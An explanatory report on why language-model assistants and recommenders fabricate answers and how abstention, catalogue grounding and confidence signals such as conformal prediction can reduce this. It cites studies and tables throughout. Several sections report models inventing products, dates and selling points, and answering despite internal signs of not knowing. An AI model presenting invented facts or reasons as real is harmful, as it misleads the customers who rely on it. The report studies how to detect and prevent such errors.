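| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

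The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the safeguard lowered in every case. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rate. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut errors from 44 to 14 per cent of questions but lowered accuracy by 7 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

The safeguard helped every model when the scoring was stated. The third column is a weaker comparison than it looks, however, because it covers the case where mistakes carry no penalty. Abstaining makes no sense in that case, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

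Stating a penalty of 1 also raised every model's score without the safeguard, most of all Grok 4's, which went from 0.02 to 0.22. The models did respond to the stated penalty, but they didn't hold back enough when it was 3 or 9. At those penalties, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

Customers rarely state a penalty for a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A shop could state one for them by writing in the assistant's instructions how bad a wrong recommendation is. These results suggest that this would reduce guessing, although the models answered factual questions and did not make recommendations.

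### What happened when a model had to guess

In the same research, Kalai and colleagues came close to testing forced answers directly. They also gave the questions to two smaller OpenAI models, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to always make a best guess.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
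| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, almost ten new mistakes for each new right answer. About 9 per cent of the extra guesses were right. A shop whose recommendations succeeded at that rate could still recommend films, but with the values assumed for returnable boots, it would need a success rate above 27 per cent.

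The instruction hardly affected o4-mini, which already answered almost everything. Forcing an answer does the most harm to a model that would otherwise have held back. The usual accuracy score doesn't show this difference. When the models aren't told how answers are scored, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, even though it makes more than three times as many errors.

A wrong guess isn't always a fabrication. A model that writes "I'm not sure, but my best guess is 1987" hasn't presented the date as a fact. The test scored only whether answers were right, so its results don't show how many came with a warning that the model was unsure. If a shop's record has a field for the item but none for doubt, even an honest guess will look like a plain recommendation.

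### Inside the model

Two studies have examined how the decision to answer arises inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. They found a circuit (a group of connected parts) that by default leads the model to say it can't answer. When the model recognises a name, other parts switch this circuit off.

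A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* illustrates the idea with two names. The model has learned a lot about the basketball player Michael Jordan, so it is right to answer questions about him. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may also be familiar enough to switch off the default of declining to answer, even when the model lacks the fact requested, and it may then invent an answer.

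If product names work the same way, a well-known boot of unknown width would be riskier than an unfamiliar boot. The well-known name would switch off the default even though the model had no information about the width.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The researchers took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Insufficient evidence". A positive result predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of the result matched what the models went on to write in 97.6 per cent of cases.

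The questions came from three collections. One contains questions with no definite answer, another pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, and the third has questions with a necessary document removed. The difference in scores was usually lower for unanswerable questions. It averaged 0.81 at separating them from answerable ones, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Even so, the models were about to answer 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for one Qwen model to 41 per cent for one Gemma model.

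Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that promote answering or abstaining. They attached an adjustable gate to each part and trained the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them all. Parts whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open promote abstaining, and parts whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close promote answering. In the median model, 5.2 per cent of the parts fell into one of these groups. The parts that promote answering tended to come earlier in the network, so the model already leaned strongly towards an answer by the time the parts that promote abstaining acted.

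The researchers then strengthened each group up to threefold.

| Change to the network | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Stronger abstaining parts | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Stronger answering parts | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Strengthening the abstaining parts reduced unsupported answers by a third but made the models decline many more questions they could have answered. Even a thousandfold increase didn't eliminate unsupported answers. Strengthening the answering parts tenfold almost eliminated wrongly declined questions.

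Removing the abstaining parts made the models answer more often, as expected, with 17.1 per cent of decisions changing from abstaining to answering and 7.8 per cent changing the other way. But removing the answering parts also made the models answer more often, with 31.7 per cent of decisions changing to answering and 3.4 per cent changing to abstaining. It also lowered the measure of how well the models separated the two kinds of question by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random parts. The answering parts therefore seem to help a model recognise which questions it can answer, as well as making it more likely to respond.

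These results suggest that the model sometimes invents an answer despite internal signs that it lacks one. The results cover only small models and unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues found similar parts in two larger models, but they didn't study recommendations.

Their measurement also suggests why a rigid format could do harm. If the decision to abstain usually shows in the first word, a format that requires the answer to begin with a product name leaves the model no chance to express that decision. This is an inference, because the researchers didn't vary the answer format.

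### Invented products in recommendation lists

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) provides direct evidence about recommendations. For each of three catalogues, Ravikumar gave four language models the 30 most recent choices of about 300 people and asked for ten recommendations per person. The models couldn't see the catalogues, so they had to name items from memory. The table gives the share of recommended items that weren't in the catalogue.

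| Model | Films (MovieLens) | Local businesses (Yelp) | Toys (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | 11.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.7% | 38.7% | 61.0% |

About half of the recommended toys were missing from a catalogue of 890,874 products. The rates for films were low, but if 1.2 per cent of recommended films are missing and the errors are independent, about one in nine ten-film lists contains at least one missing film.

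Ravikumar suggests that the models had memorised films, which many websites discuss, but not toys, which rarely appear outside shop pages. A comparison within the toy catalogue supports this. He hid from the models a product each person had chosen, then grouped people by how popular that product was. When the hidden product was popular, 52.1 per cent of Mistral's recommendations were in the catalogue, compared with 28.2 per cent when it was less popular. That fits the prediction about rarely seen facts, but nobody counted how often each toy appeared in the training text.

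These rates don't show how often the models invented a toy, because a toy missing from the catalogue may still be real. The toy data dates from 2023 and the models made their recommendations in May 2026, so some of the missing toys may have come out in between. Others may never have been included in Amazon's data. The result is much the same for the customer, since the shop can't sell her the toy.

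The result also depends heavily on how titles are matched to catalogue entries. A common rule accepts a title if it contains all the words of an entry, so a short entry such as "Wooden Train" would match a long invented title that includes both words. In a sample of toys, this rule matched 93.8 per cent of titles to the catalogue, while a person who compared the titles with likely entries matched 48.9 per cent. Ravikumar therefore used a language model as the judge, after checking it against 201 human decisions. For toys, he estimates that between 41.5 and 60.7 per cent of items are missing from the catalogue.

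This may be one reason studies disagree. *SRBench* (2026) reports fabrication rates generally below 0.01 per cent for two Llama models given people's full histories. Llama-3.2's rate rose to 7.44 per cent for beauty products when it was given only five past choices, while the rates for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3 stayed low throughout. The rise suggests that a short history can make fabrication more likely, but it is one result for a small model.

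Far less is known about invented reasons. Ravikumar checked titles but not explanations. *RecRM-Bench* labels 33 per cent of its examples as item hallucinations, 12 per cent as content hallucinations and 65 per cent as neither. The total exceeds 100 per cent, presumably because some examples contain both kinds. The collection was built to train and test systems that detect hallucinations, so these shares don't show how often a working assistant invents reasons.

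Ravikumar also did not test whether requiring a list causes invention. He asked for ten items every time and never allowed a shorter list. When he tried a prompt that directed the model's attention to the Yelp catalogue, the share of missing items fell from 12.9 to 1.5 per cent for Llama and from 14.4 to 8.9 per cent for Claude. Clearer instructions can therefore prevent many missing items, even when the model still has to recommend something.

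### Restricting the model to the catalogue

Many designers regard fabrication as an engineering problem with a known solution called grounding, which ties the model's output to real data. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several versions. The system can list real candidates in the prompt and have the model choose among them. It can give each item a code and have the model generate codes instead of titles. It can also let the model write freely and then replace any invented title with the most similar real one, as the BIGRec method does.

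If software permits only codes or titles from the catalogue, the model can't name a product that doesn't exist. This is a strong reason not to treat Ravikumar's figures as typical of shops, because he tested models without grounding. A shop that connects its assistant to its stock should get far fewer recommendations for missing items.

But this kind of grounding still forces an answer. If the model has to choose from the catalogue and nothing in it fits, it will name a real but unsuitable boot, as a scoring recommender would. That is an improvement on inventing a boot when the customer can judge the suggestion for herself, but much less of one when she can't.

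Replacing an invented title with a real one can also leave the item with a reason that may not apply to it. Suppose the assistant recommends a nonexistent boot, the "Fellside Wide", for its generous width. The software replaces it with the closest title in the catalogue, the Fellside, whose width is unknown. If the software keeps the original explanation, the customer reads that the Fellside is generously wide. The item now passes the catalogue check, so the error is harder to spot than the invented title was.

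The model can also invent a reason directly. According to the survey, models often lack accurate information about new items and changing preferences, which leads to invented explanations and unrealistic reasoning. A catalogue check confirms that the Fellside exists, but it can't catch an invented claim such as "extra room at the toes". To catch that, the software would have to compare the claim with a cited source.

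Giving the model the product's full record helps, because it can then copy the weight and price instead of recalling them, but this doesn't supply a width that the record lacks. Mohsin and colleagues also argue that retrieval, in which the system finds documents and adds them to the prompt, has limits. Irrelevant passages take up some of the prompt's limited room, and the model may not follow the relevant ones when it writes. An assistant could retrieve nine hundred reviews of the Fellside and still miss the two that mention its narrow fit.

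Grounding therefore works best for the item itself, less well for attributes on record, and worst for reasons that depend on missing facts. Catalogue grounding may increase invented reasons if the shop also requires an explanation for every choice, because the model has to pick a real boot and justify it even if no justification exists. This risk is plausible and a shop can test for it, but the evidence on invented titles doesn't show how large it is.

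### Fabrication when the model may decline

Being forced to answer can't be the only cause of fabrication, because models also make up answers when they are allowed to decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the *Nature* article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

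*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a much larger test. The researchers invented 200 names of bacterial species and asked 57 language models how much is known about each. The prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species. "NA" was always the right answer, but the models assigned a level of knowledge in 33.6 per cent of 11,399 responses.

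The rate varied widely between models. GPT-5-nano invented an answer 0.5 per cent of the time, GPT-5 2.5 per cent and Llama-3.2-3B 92 per cent. Permission to decline seems to prevent nearly all invention by GPT-5-nano, at least with made-up species, but it is almost useless for a model like Llama-3.2-3B.

On these figures, removing "NA" could have raised Llama's fabrication rate by at most 8 percentage points, because it already answered 92 per cent of the time, but GPT-5-nano's by up to 99.5 points. Like the results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, this suggests that a compulsory field increases fabrication by models that would otherwise often answer "NA", but makes little difference to models that rarely do.

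Unlike a made-up species, a wide boot is a real kind of product, and the shop may well stock some. The model has to detect that the width is missing from otherwise good records, which may be harder than detecting a strange name. A model that declines almost every invented species could still accept the Fellside as wide.

### Compulsory fields

Whether a compulsory field leads to invention probably depends on what the software accepts in it.

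| What the item field accepts | What the model can do when it has no suitable boot |
|---|---|
| Any text, but not a blank | Name an unsuitable boot, invent one, or write "none" |
| One catalogue entry | Name an unsuitable boot |
| One catalogue entry or a blank | Name an unsuitable boot or leave the field blank |

A model can write "none" in a free-text field, so the field doesn't strictly force it to invent an answer. But if the instructions require a product name, the model may treat "none" as a failure to follow them, and a later program may search the catalogue for a product with that name. The model therefore has to be allowed to leave the field blank, and the instructions should specify when to do so.

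The assistant also needs to be able to leave the reason field blank. Suppose the shop lets it leave the item blank but requires two selling points for every boot it does name. If the catalogue lists only a price and a size for a new boot, the assistant may invent a "supportive sole" to supply the second selling point.

None of the studies above isolates the effect of a compulsory field on recommendations. The experiment on GPT-5-mini changed the instructions for factual questions, and Ravikumar's lists always had ten items. The claim that forced recommendations lead to fabrication therefore rests partly on an analogy with factual questions. The analogy is reasonable, because recommending a boot can also depend on a fact the model may not know, such as the boot's width. But an assistant with a catalogue can look up many of these facts, and a recommendation can be poor even when it contains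 no false claims.

A shop could test whether forced answers lead to fabrication by giving its own assistant 200 requests that the catalogue can't meet, such as one for a waterproof boot when the shop stocks none. The assistant would answer each request twice, once with a required item field and once with an item field that can be left blank. Staff would then count the invented products, attributes and reasons in each set of answers. Because both sets would use the same model, requests and catalogue, any consistent difference would come from the field.

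The shop should repeat the test with 200 requests that it can meet. If the assistant leaves the field blank for many of those too, the shop would have to weigh the lost recommendations against the fabricated ones it avoided. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, strengthening the parts that promote abstaining prevented 9.9 unsupported answers per hundred unanswerable questions, but it also made the models decline another 9.5 of every hundred questions they could have answered.

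## Whether a system can tell that its evidence is weak

Leaving a field blank helps only if the assistant does so for the right requests. To identify them, it needs some sign, before the customer orders, that its evidence is weaker for one boot than for another.

A confidence signal must rank predictions so that those with lower confidence are wrong more often. If the shop compares the signal with a threshold such as 0.70, the scores must also be calibrated, meaning that predictions scored 0.70 are right about 70 per cent of the time. Poor ranking is harder to fix than poor calibration. Suppose an assistant reports 0.9 for boots that fit 70 per cent of the time and 0.8 for boots that fit 50 per cent of the time. The shop can correct both scores from its sales records. But if both groups fit 60 per cent of the time, correcting the scores will not separate the good recommendations from the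 bad ones.

### Signals for scoring recommenders

The simplest measure of how much evidence a system has about an item is the number of ratings the item has received. In *Estimating and Evaluating the Uncertainty of Rating Predictions and Top-n Recommendations*, Coscrato and Bridge (2023) point out that this count is the same for every user, so a horror film gets equal confidence for someone who loves horror and someone who hates it. They also point out that the count stays the same if the service replaces a good prediction model with a bad one. Counting the user's own ratings is even less useful for building a list, because every item gets the same figure for that user.

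A system can also check for weak evidence by training the same model several times and comparing the predictions. Matrix factorisation starts from random numbers, so a different starting point, or seed, can lead to different predictions. Suppose five versions predict 4.1, 4.0, 4.2, 4.1 and 4.1 stars for one film, and 2.9, 4.8, 3.6, 4.4 and 3.3 for another. The standard deviation is 0.06 stars for the first film and 0.70 for the second, which suggests that the data is too weak to predict the viewer's rating of the second film reliably.

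Disagreement between versions of a model can be measured for each pair of user and item, but it misses any error that all the versions share. If a catalogue doesn't list boot widths, five models can agree that the Fellside is an excellent boot for someone with wide feet. Training five models also takes about five times as much computation as training one.

A single model can instead predict a whole distribution of ratings. In the learned beta distributions of Knyazev and Oosterhuis, each user and each item has a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow with a direction and a length. The angle between the two arrows gives the mean μ, and the length of their sum gives the confidence ν:

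μ = ½ + ½ cos(angle between the arrows)

ν = length of (user arrow + item arrow)

The best versions then adjust the result for each user and each item. The model divides the range from 0 to 1 into one section per rating, and the area under the curve in each section is the probability of that rating. Training adjusts the arrows until the ratings people gave have high probabilities.

Suppose two films both have a mean of 0.8, but ν is 5 for the first and 1.25 for the second. With five equal sections, the probabilities are:

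| Rating | First film (ν = 5) | Second film (ν = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 59% | 67% |
| 4 stars | 28% | 13% |
| 3 stars | 10% | 8% |
| 2 stars | 2% | 7% |
| 1 star | Under 1% | 5% |

The second film is more likely to get five stars, but it is also over four times as likely to get one or two. A viewer choosing for a family evening might prefer the first film.

Knyazev and Oosterhuis tested the method on ten million MovieLens ratings. Its typical error was 0.776 stars, compared with 0.780 for ordinary matrix factorisation, so adding a measure of confidence did not make the predictions less accurate. They also report that the method's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than was the case for two earlier methods. But they excluded users and films that had no training ratings, and they split the ratings at random instead of by date. The results therefore don't show how the method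 behaves with a new user or after someone's tastes have changed.

### Checking a signal against mistakes

Researchers have to check an uncertainty signal against outcomes because uncertainty has no true value to compare it with. Coscrato and Bridge compared nine signals on 25 million ratings from MovieLens and 100 million from Netflix, testing them on the most recent fifth of the ratings from 10,000 users.

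They first measured whether uncertain predictions had larger errors. They then measured how much more certain the right recommendations were than the average item on the same user's recommendation list. On this second measure, 0.5 means the right recommendations were half a standard deviation more certain, and a negative figure means they were less certain. The table gives the MovieLens result first, then the Netflix one.

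| Signal | Correlation with rating error | Certainty of right recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.51, 0.67 |
| Disagreement between seeds | 0.03, 0.04 | −0.34, −0.45 |
| Error predicted by a second model | 0.35, 0.28 | −0.15, −0.30 |
| Predicted spread of a bell curve | 0.04, 0.08 | 0.52, 0.69 |
| Spread of predicted star probabilities | 0.23, 0.28 | 0.28, 0.38 |

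The third signal is an estimate of the recommender's error. Coscrato and Bridge hid some of the training ratings, predicted them and recorded the errors. They then trained a second model to estimate the error as the sum of one number for the user and one for the item. This signal was the best at finding bad rating predictions on MovieLens, but on the recommendation lists, lower expected error went with worse recommendations. They suggest that this is because recommended items have the highest predicted ratings, while the second model was trained on items of every kind. A shop that tests its confidence signal on the whole catalogue could therefore choose one that fails on the few items customers see.

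The number of ratings did well on recommendation lists, but the test may have favoured it. As in Mesas and Bellogín's experiments, people are more likely to have rated popular films, so recommending one is more likely to count as right.

The result for seeds was probably poor because the five models agreed about films that none of them had learned anything about. They disagreed more about films with many ratings than about films with few, the reverse of what one would expect. A film's numbers start close to zero, and training barely changes them if the film has hardly any ratings, so all five models predict the same low rating. When Coscrato and Bridge discarded the films with the most disagreement, the average predicted rating of the recommendations fell, which fits this explanation, and the lists became less accurate.

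The spread of predicted star probabilities has a different flaw, because it makes films at the top of a list look certain even when the evidence behind them is weak. On a scale from one to five, a prediction that averages 3 can have a standard deviation of up to 2 stars, but one that averages 4.9 can't have more than about 0.62, because almost all the probability has to be on five stars.

None of the nine signals was best on every measure. Only two of the signals, including the spread of a bell curve, made the lists more accurate on both datasets when used to discard uncertain films.

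### A limit on mistakes

A signal that tends to be higher for better predictions still doesn't tell the shop how often it will be wrong. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn such a signal into a limit on the error rate. Kagita, Pujari and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Conformal Recommender System*, adapt it to recommenders. Suppose a shop wants to give each customer a shortlist that includes the boots she would keep at least 90 per cent of the time. It could follow these steps:

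1. Train the recommender on some of the sales records, and set aside 99 customers who each kept one pair. These form the calibration set.
2. Have the recommender score the pair that each of the 99 kept. Subtract the score from 1 to measure how strange the choice looked to the model.
3. When a new customer arrives, calculate the strangeness of every boot in stock for her.
4. For each boot, count how many of the 99 kept pairs were at least as strange. Add one and divide by 100. The result is called the p-value.
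5. Put every boot with a p-value above 0.10 on the shortlist.

If a boot has a strangeness of 0.65 and 24 of the 99 kept pairs were at least as strange, its p-value is 0.25 and it goes on the list. If only four were, its p-value is 0.05 and it stays off.

If the new customer is like the other 99, the pair she would keep is equally likely to take any place when all 100 choices are ranked by strangeness. The shortlist leaves it out only if it is among the ten strangest, and the chance of that is at most 10 per cent. This limit holds for any recommender, however bad. It requires only exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information, so the new customer could swap places with any of the 99.

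A bad recommender produces a long shortlist instead. If its scores have little to do with fit, customers will have kept boots with both high and low scores, so perhaps 30 of the shop's 36 models will pass. The length of the list is therefore a signal of confidence. The shop could have the assistant ask a question or refer the customer to staff whenever more than ten models pass.

The 90 per cent is an average over customers. If a tenth of them have wide feet, the shortlist could include the right pair for only half of that group and for 94.4 per cent of everyone else, and the shop would still meet its target. The target also doesn't restrict the other boots on the list, so a shortlist of 30 meets it even if only one pair fits.

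A later method, conformal risk control, can limit the share of bad items directly. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, use it to limit unwanted videos. The system removes videos that fail a threshold, and the method chooses the threshold from the records of past users. For *n* users, a worst possible loss of *B* and a target of α, it picks the mildest threshold at which

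(total loss of the *n* users + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra *B* stands for a new user with the worst possible experience. Suppose a page has ten slots, the loss is the share of slots with an unwanted video, and the target is 2 per cent. The losses of 999 past users may then add up to at most 19, because (19 + 1)/1,000 = 0.02. On average, a new user will see unwanted videos in no more than 2 per cent of slots, provided that new and past users are exchangeable and that a stricter threshold never makes anyone's page worse.

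De Toni and colleagues tested the method on data from 7,601 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, who had pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once in a month. Even in this group, over 95 per cent rejected fewer than one in a hundred of the videos they watched. Watch time was little help in identifying other unwanted videos, because it followed much the same pattern for rejected videos as for the rest. A recommender that treats a full viewing as approval can therefore be confident in recommending videos the viewer does not want.

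Removing videos leaves a shorter page, so De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with videos the person has watched before and not rejected. These repeats are fairly safe, since only about 0.11 per cent of repeated videos were rejected the second time but not the first, although this affected more than 8 per cent of users. The method suits short videos better than products such as boots, because a customer with a new pair seldom wants to see it recommended again.

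Exchangeability is easy to break. If a manufacturer makes this year's boots narrower, last year's 99 customers are no longer a fair sample. A change to the recommender can have the same effect, because customers then see and buy different boots.

### When a stricter threshold makes things worse

People usually assume that a system becomes more accurate as it discards more of its uncertain predictions. *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, a preprint of March 2026 by Ronald Doku, works out when this is true. Accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, no band of lower-confidence predictions is more accurate than everything above it. For any two confidence levels *a* and *b*, with *a* below *b*:

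accuracy between *a* and *b* ≤ accuracy at *b* and above

Suppose a shop sorts its recommendations into three equal bands, and 50 per cent of those in the low band succeed, 80 per cent in the middle band and 70 per cent in the high band. The overall success rate is 67 per cent. Dropping the low band raises it to 75 per cent, but also dropping the middle band, which has the highest success rate, lowers it to 70 per cent.

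Doku calls the theorem straightforward, and its proof needs little more than the fact that an average lies between the values being averaged. A shop can use it as a test on past data before setting a threshold. Each band needs a fairly large number of cases. With 100 cases per band, a ten-point difference like the one between the middle and high bands has a standard error of about six points, so it could easily be chance. With 400 per band, the standard error is about three points.

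The preprint mainly tries to explain why the condition fails. Doku calls uncertainty structural if it comes from too little data, as with a new user, and contextual if it comes from circumstances missing from the model's data, such as a change in taste. He expects rating counts to work for structural uncertainty but not for contextual uncertainty, because a long record of old ratings may reflect tastes the person no longer has.

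He tested this on the 100,000 ratings of MovieLens-100K. In separate tests, the model predicted ratings by new users, ratings of new films, and later ratings from earlier ones. The table shows the typical error in stars after he removed the least certain predictions. It is measured as root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight.

| Test and signal | None removed | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
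|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users, rating counts | 1.057 | 1.034 | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.015 | 1.012 |
| New films, rating counts | 1.068 | 1.067 | 1.063 | 1.063 | 1.062 | 1.062 |
| Later ratings, rating counts | 1.027 | 1.023 | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.034 | 1.035 |
| Later ratings, time since last rating and similar data | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Later ratings, disagreement between five seeds | 1.024 | 1.014 | 1.008 | 1.003 | 1.004 | 1.001 |
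| Later ratings, removed at random | 1.027 | 1.028 | 1.026 | 1.024 | 1.025 | 1.028 |

For new users, removing the predictions with the lowest counts reduced the error at every step. For later ratings, it helped at first, but with 25 per cent removed, the error was higher than if the system had kept every prediction. Using disagreement between seeds to choose which predictions to remove worked much better.

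These effects are small. The largest, for new users, is 0.045 stars, or about 4 per cent of the error, and few viewers would notice it. The gain for new films is 0.006 stars, while removing predictions at random changed the error by up to 0.003 stars. New users have no ratings to count, so the signal for them was the number of ratings each film had. Removing the least certain predictions therefore dropped the films with the fewest ratings.

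The success of seeds also contradicts Coscrato and Bridge, who found that disagreement barely correlated with rating errors and was a poor guide to the quality of recommendation lists. Doku used far fewer ratings, a much smaller model and a different training method, so either result could be specific to its set-up. A designer who wants to use this signal should test it on the service's own data, and on the items the service recommends.

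Doku tried to make rating counts work better by updating the thresholds as tastes changed. He split the later ratings into four blocks and set the thresholds for each block using the one before. With 15 per cent of predictions removed, the average error was 1.032 with updated thresholds and 1.028 with fixed ones. Nearly all of that difference came from the first block, which had no earlier block to set its thresholds from, so updating had almost no effect. New thresholds can't help if the signal ranks the predictions in the wrong order.

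The shopping results are weaker than they look. On three public datasets, Doku sorted visits to online shops, or people who had clicked on adverts, into confidence tiers and compared how often a purchase or other conversion followed in each tier.

| Dataset | High tier | Middle tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetailRocket | 4.4% | 0.9% | Empty |
| Criteo | 14.5% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Yoochoose | 11.6% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

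The tiers are in the right order in every case, but RetailRocket had nobody in the low tier, so it tests only one comparison between tiers. For Criteo and Yoochoose, the "confidence" is the predicted probability of a conversion, and people with higher predicted probabilities converted more often. That is a good test of the score, but it doesn't show whether the system could tell well-supported scores from poorly supported ones. The check was still useful on Criteo, where it exposed a problem with an earlier, hand-made formula that led to the low tier converting more often than the middle one.

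Doku also tested a system that assigns hospital patients to one of 12 care pathways. It was right in 34.8 per cent of 10,000 cases, and its accuracy rose with each increase in the threshold.

| Confidence threshold | Cases the system still decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

The system can clearly identify its most reliable decisions, but there are very few of them. At 93 per cent accuracy, it would still leave staff to handle 97 of every 100 patients, and about 20 of the 300 cases it decided automatically would be wrong.

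All these tests used stored data, and the evidence that rating counts fail under change comes from a single dataset. The explanation still applies to the customer with a wide foot. A missing fact such as width is contextual in Doku's sense because the model has no data on it, however many people have rated the boot. With nine hundred ratings, the Fellside would get high confidence, and five models trained on those ratings would probably agree. Neither the rating count nor the agreement would alert her that the width is missing, but a simple check for a width field in the catalogue would.

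### Asking a language model how sure it is

A language model can state its confidence in words or as a percentage. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) cites research which found that these statements are often overconfident and that asking for them in different ways improves them unevenly.

A second method uses the scores a model gives to possible next words. The software shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and subtracts the score for "False" from the score for "True". If *z* is the difference, the probability that the answer is right is

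p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A difference of *z* = 2 gives a probability of 0.88. If answers with that difference are right only half the time, the developer can replace *z* with αz + β, choosing α and β so that the probabilities match past results. With α = 0.5 and β = −1, a difference of 2 becomes 0 and the probability becomes 0.5.

Terven and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The correction reduced the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.314 to 0.189, where 0 is perfect. But it didn't change their order, so the score for how well the signal ranked right answers above wrong ones stayed at 0.779, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

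A third method is to ask several times and compare the answers. Suppose a shop asks a model ten times how the Fellside fits, and four answers mean "roomy", three "average" and three "narrow". Entropy measures the disagreement:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where *p* is the share of answers with each meaning. Here it is 1.57 bits, and if all ten answers meant "roomy" it would be 0. Grouping the answers by meaning is important, because "plenty of space" and "a generous fit" agree even though they share no words. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of answering twice is a simple version of this method.

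In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an assessment in which its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer. A user who asks once can't see that the answer would have been different the day before. Repeating the question can reveal such differences, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

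Full Fact also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current and describing rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. If a chatbot gives the same outdated figure every day, comparing its answers will make the figure look certain. A claim that a boot has a "roomy fit" would look certain in the same way if the model had learned it from an advertisement.

### Training a model to abstain

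Developers can also train a system to abstain, either by changing the model that writes the answers or by leaving it unchanged and training a second model, called a selector, to decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches using a score that depends on a threshold τ. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and an abstention earns 0, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above τ.

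To train the selector, they had Qwen answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each and marked all 8,000 answers right or wrong. They then trained a copy of Qwen with a small set of added parameters to predict each mark from the question and answer alone. They calibrated it on 500 more trivia questions and tested it at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The test included 2,000 new questions from the same collection, TriviaQA, and 500 from NQ-Open. The table averages coverage over the two thresholds and pools the errors.

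| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: answers that were wrong | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Calibrated true-or-false signal | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Best version of the retrained model | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Even when the prompt stated the threshold, Qwen answered most questions and got so many wrong that it would have scored better by never answering. On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the true-or-false signal and made fewer mistakes. Most of the extra answers came at the stricter threshold, where the true-or-false signal let through only two answers in 2,000.

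The results for the retrained model were inconclusive. Terven and colleagues retrained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses to a question and training favours those that score higher than the others. They compared several versions of the method, but the differences between versions varied across training runs and could have been due to chance.

The paper also identifies a weakness in the method. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question, two right and six wrong. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and the other seven average −0.71, a difference of 0.86. At a threshold of 0.60, those scores become 0.40 and −0.46, but the difference is still 0.86. Changing the threshold has no effect on this difference unless at least one of the eight responses is an abstention, so a model that never abstains is not directly trained on when to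 do so.

The selector was less successful on the second collection, NQ-Open. It ranked right answers above wrong ones much better than the original signal did, but its probabilities were too high. At the 0.85 threshold, only 66 per cent of the answers it released were right. Its average score was slightly below zero, so always abstaining would have been better.

The marking software accepted only answers that matched a list, so it marked some correct answers wrong. A person who reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT found 40 such cases. Correcting these marks left the selector's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged, but still didn't establish that it beat always abstaining on NQ-Open. The study covers one fairly small model and short questions, and larger models may do better.

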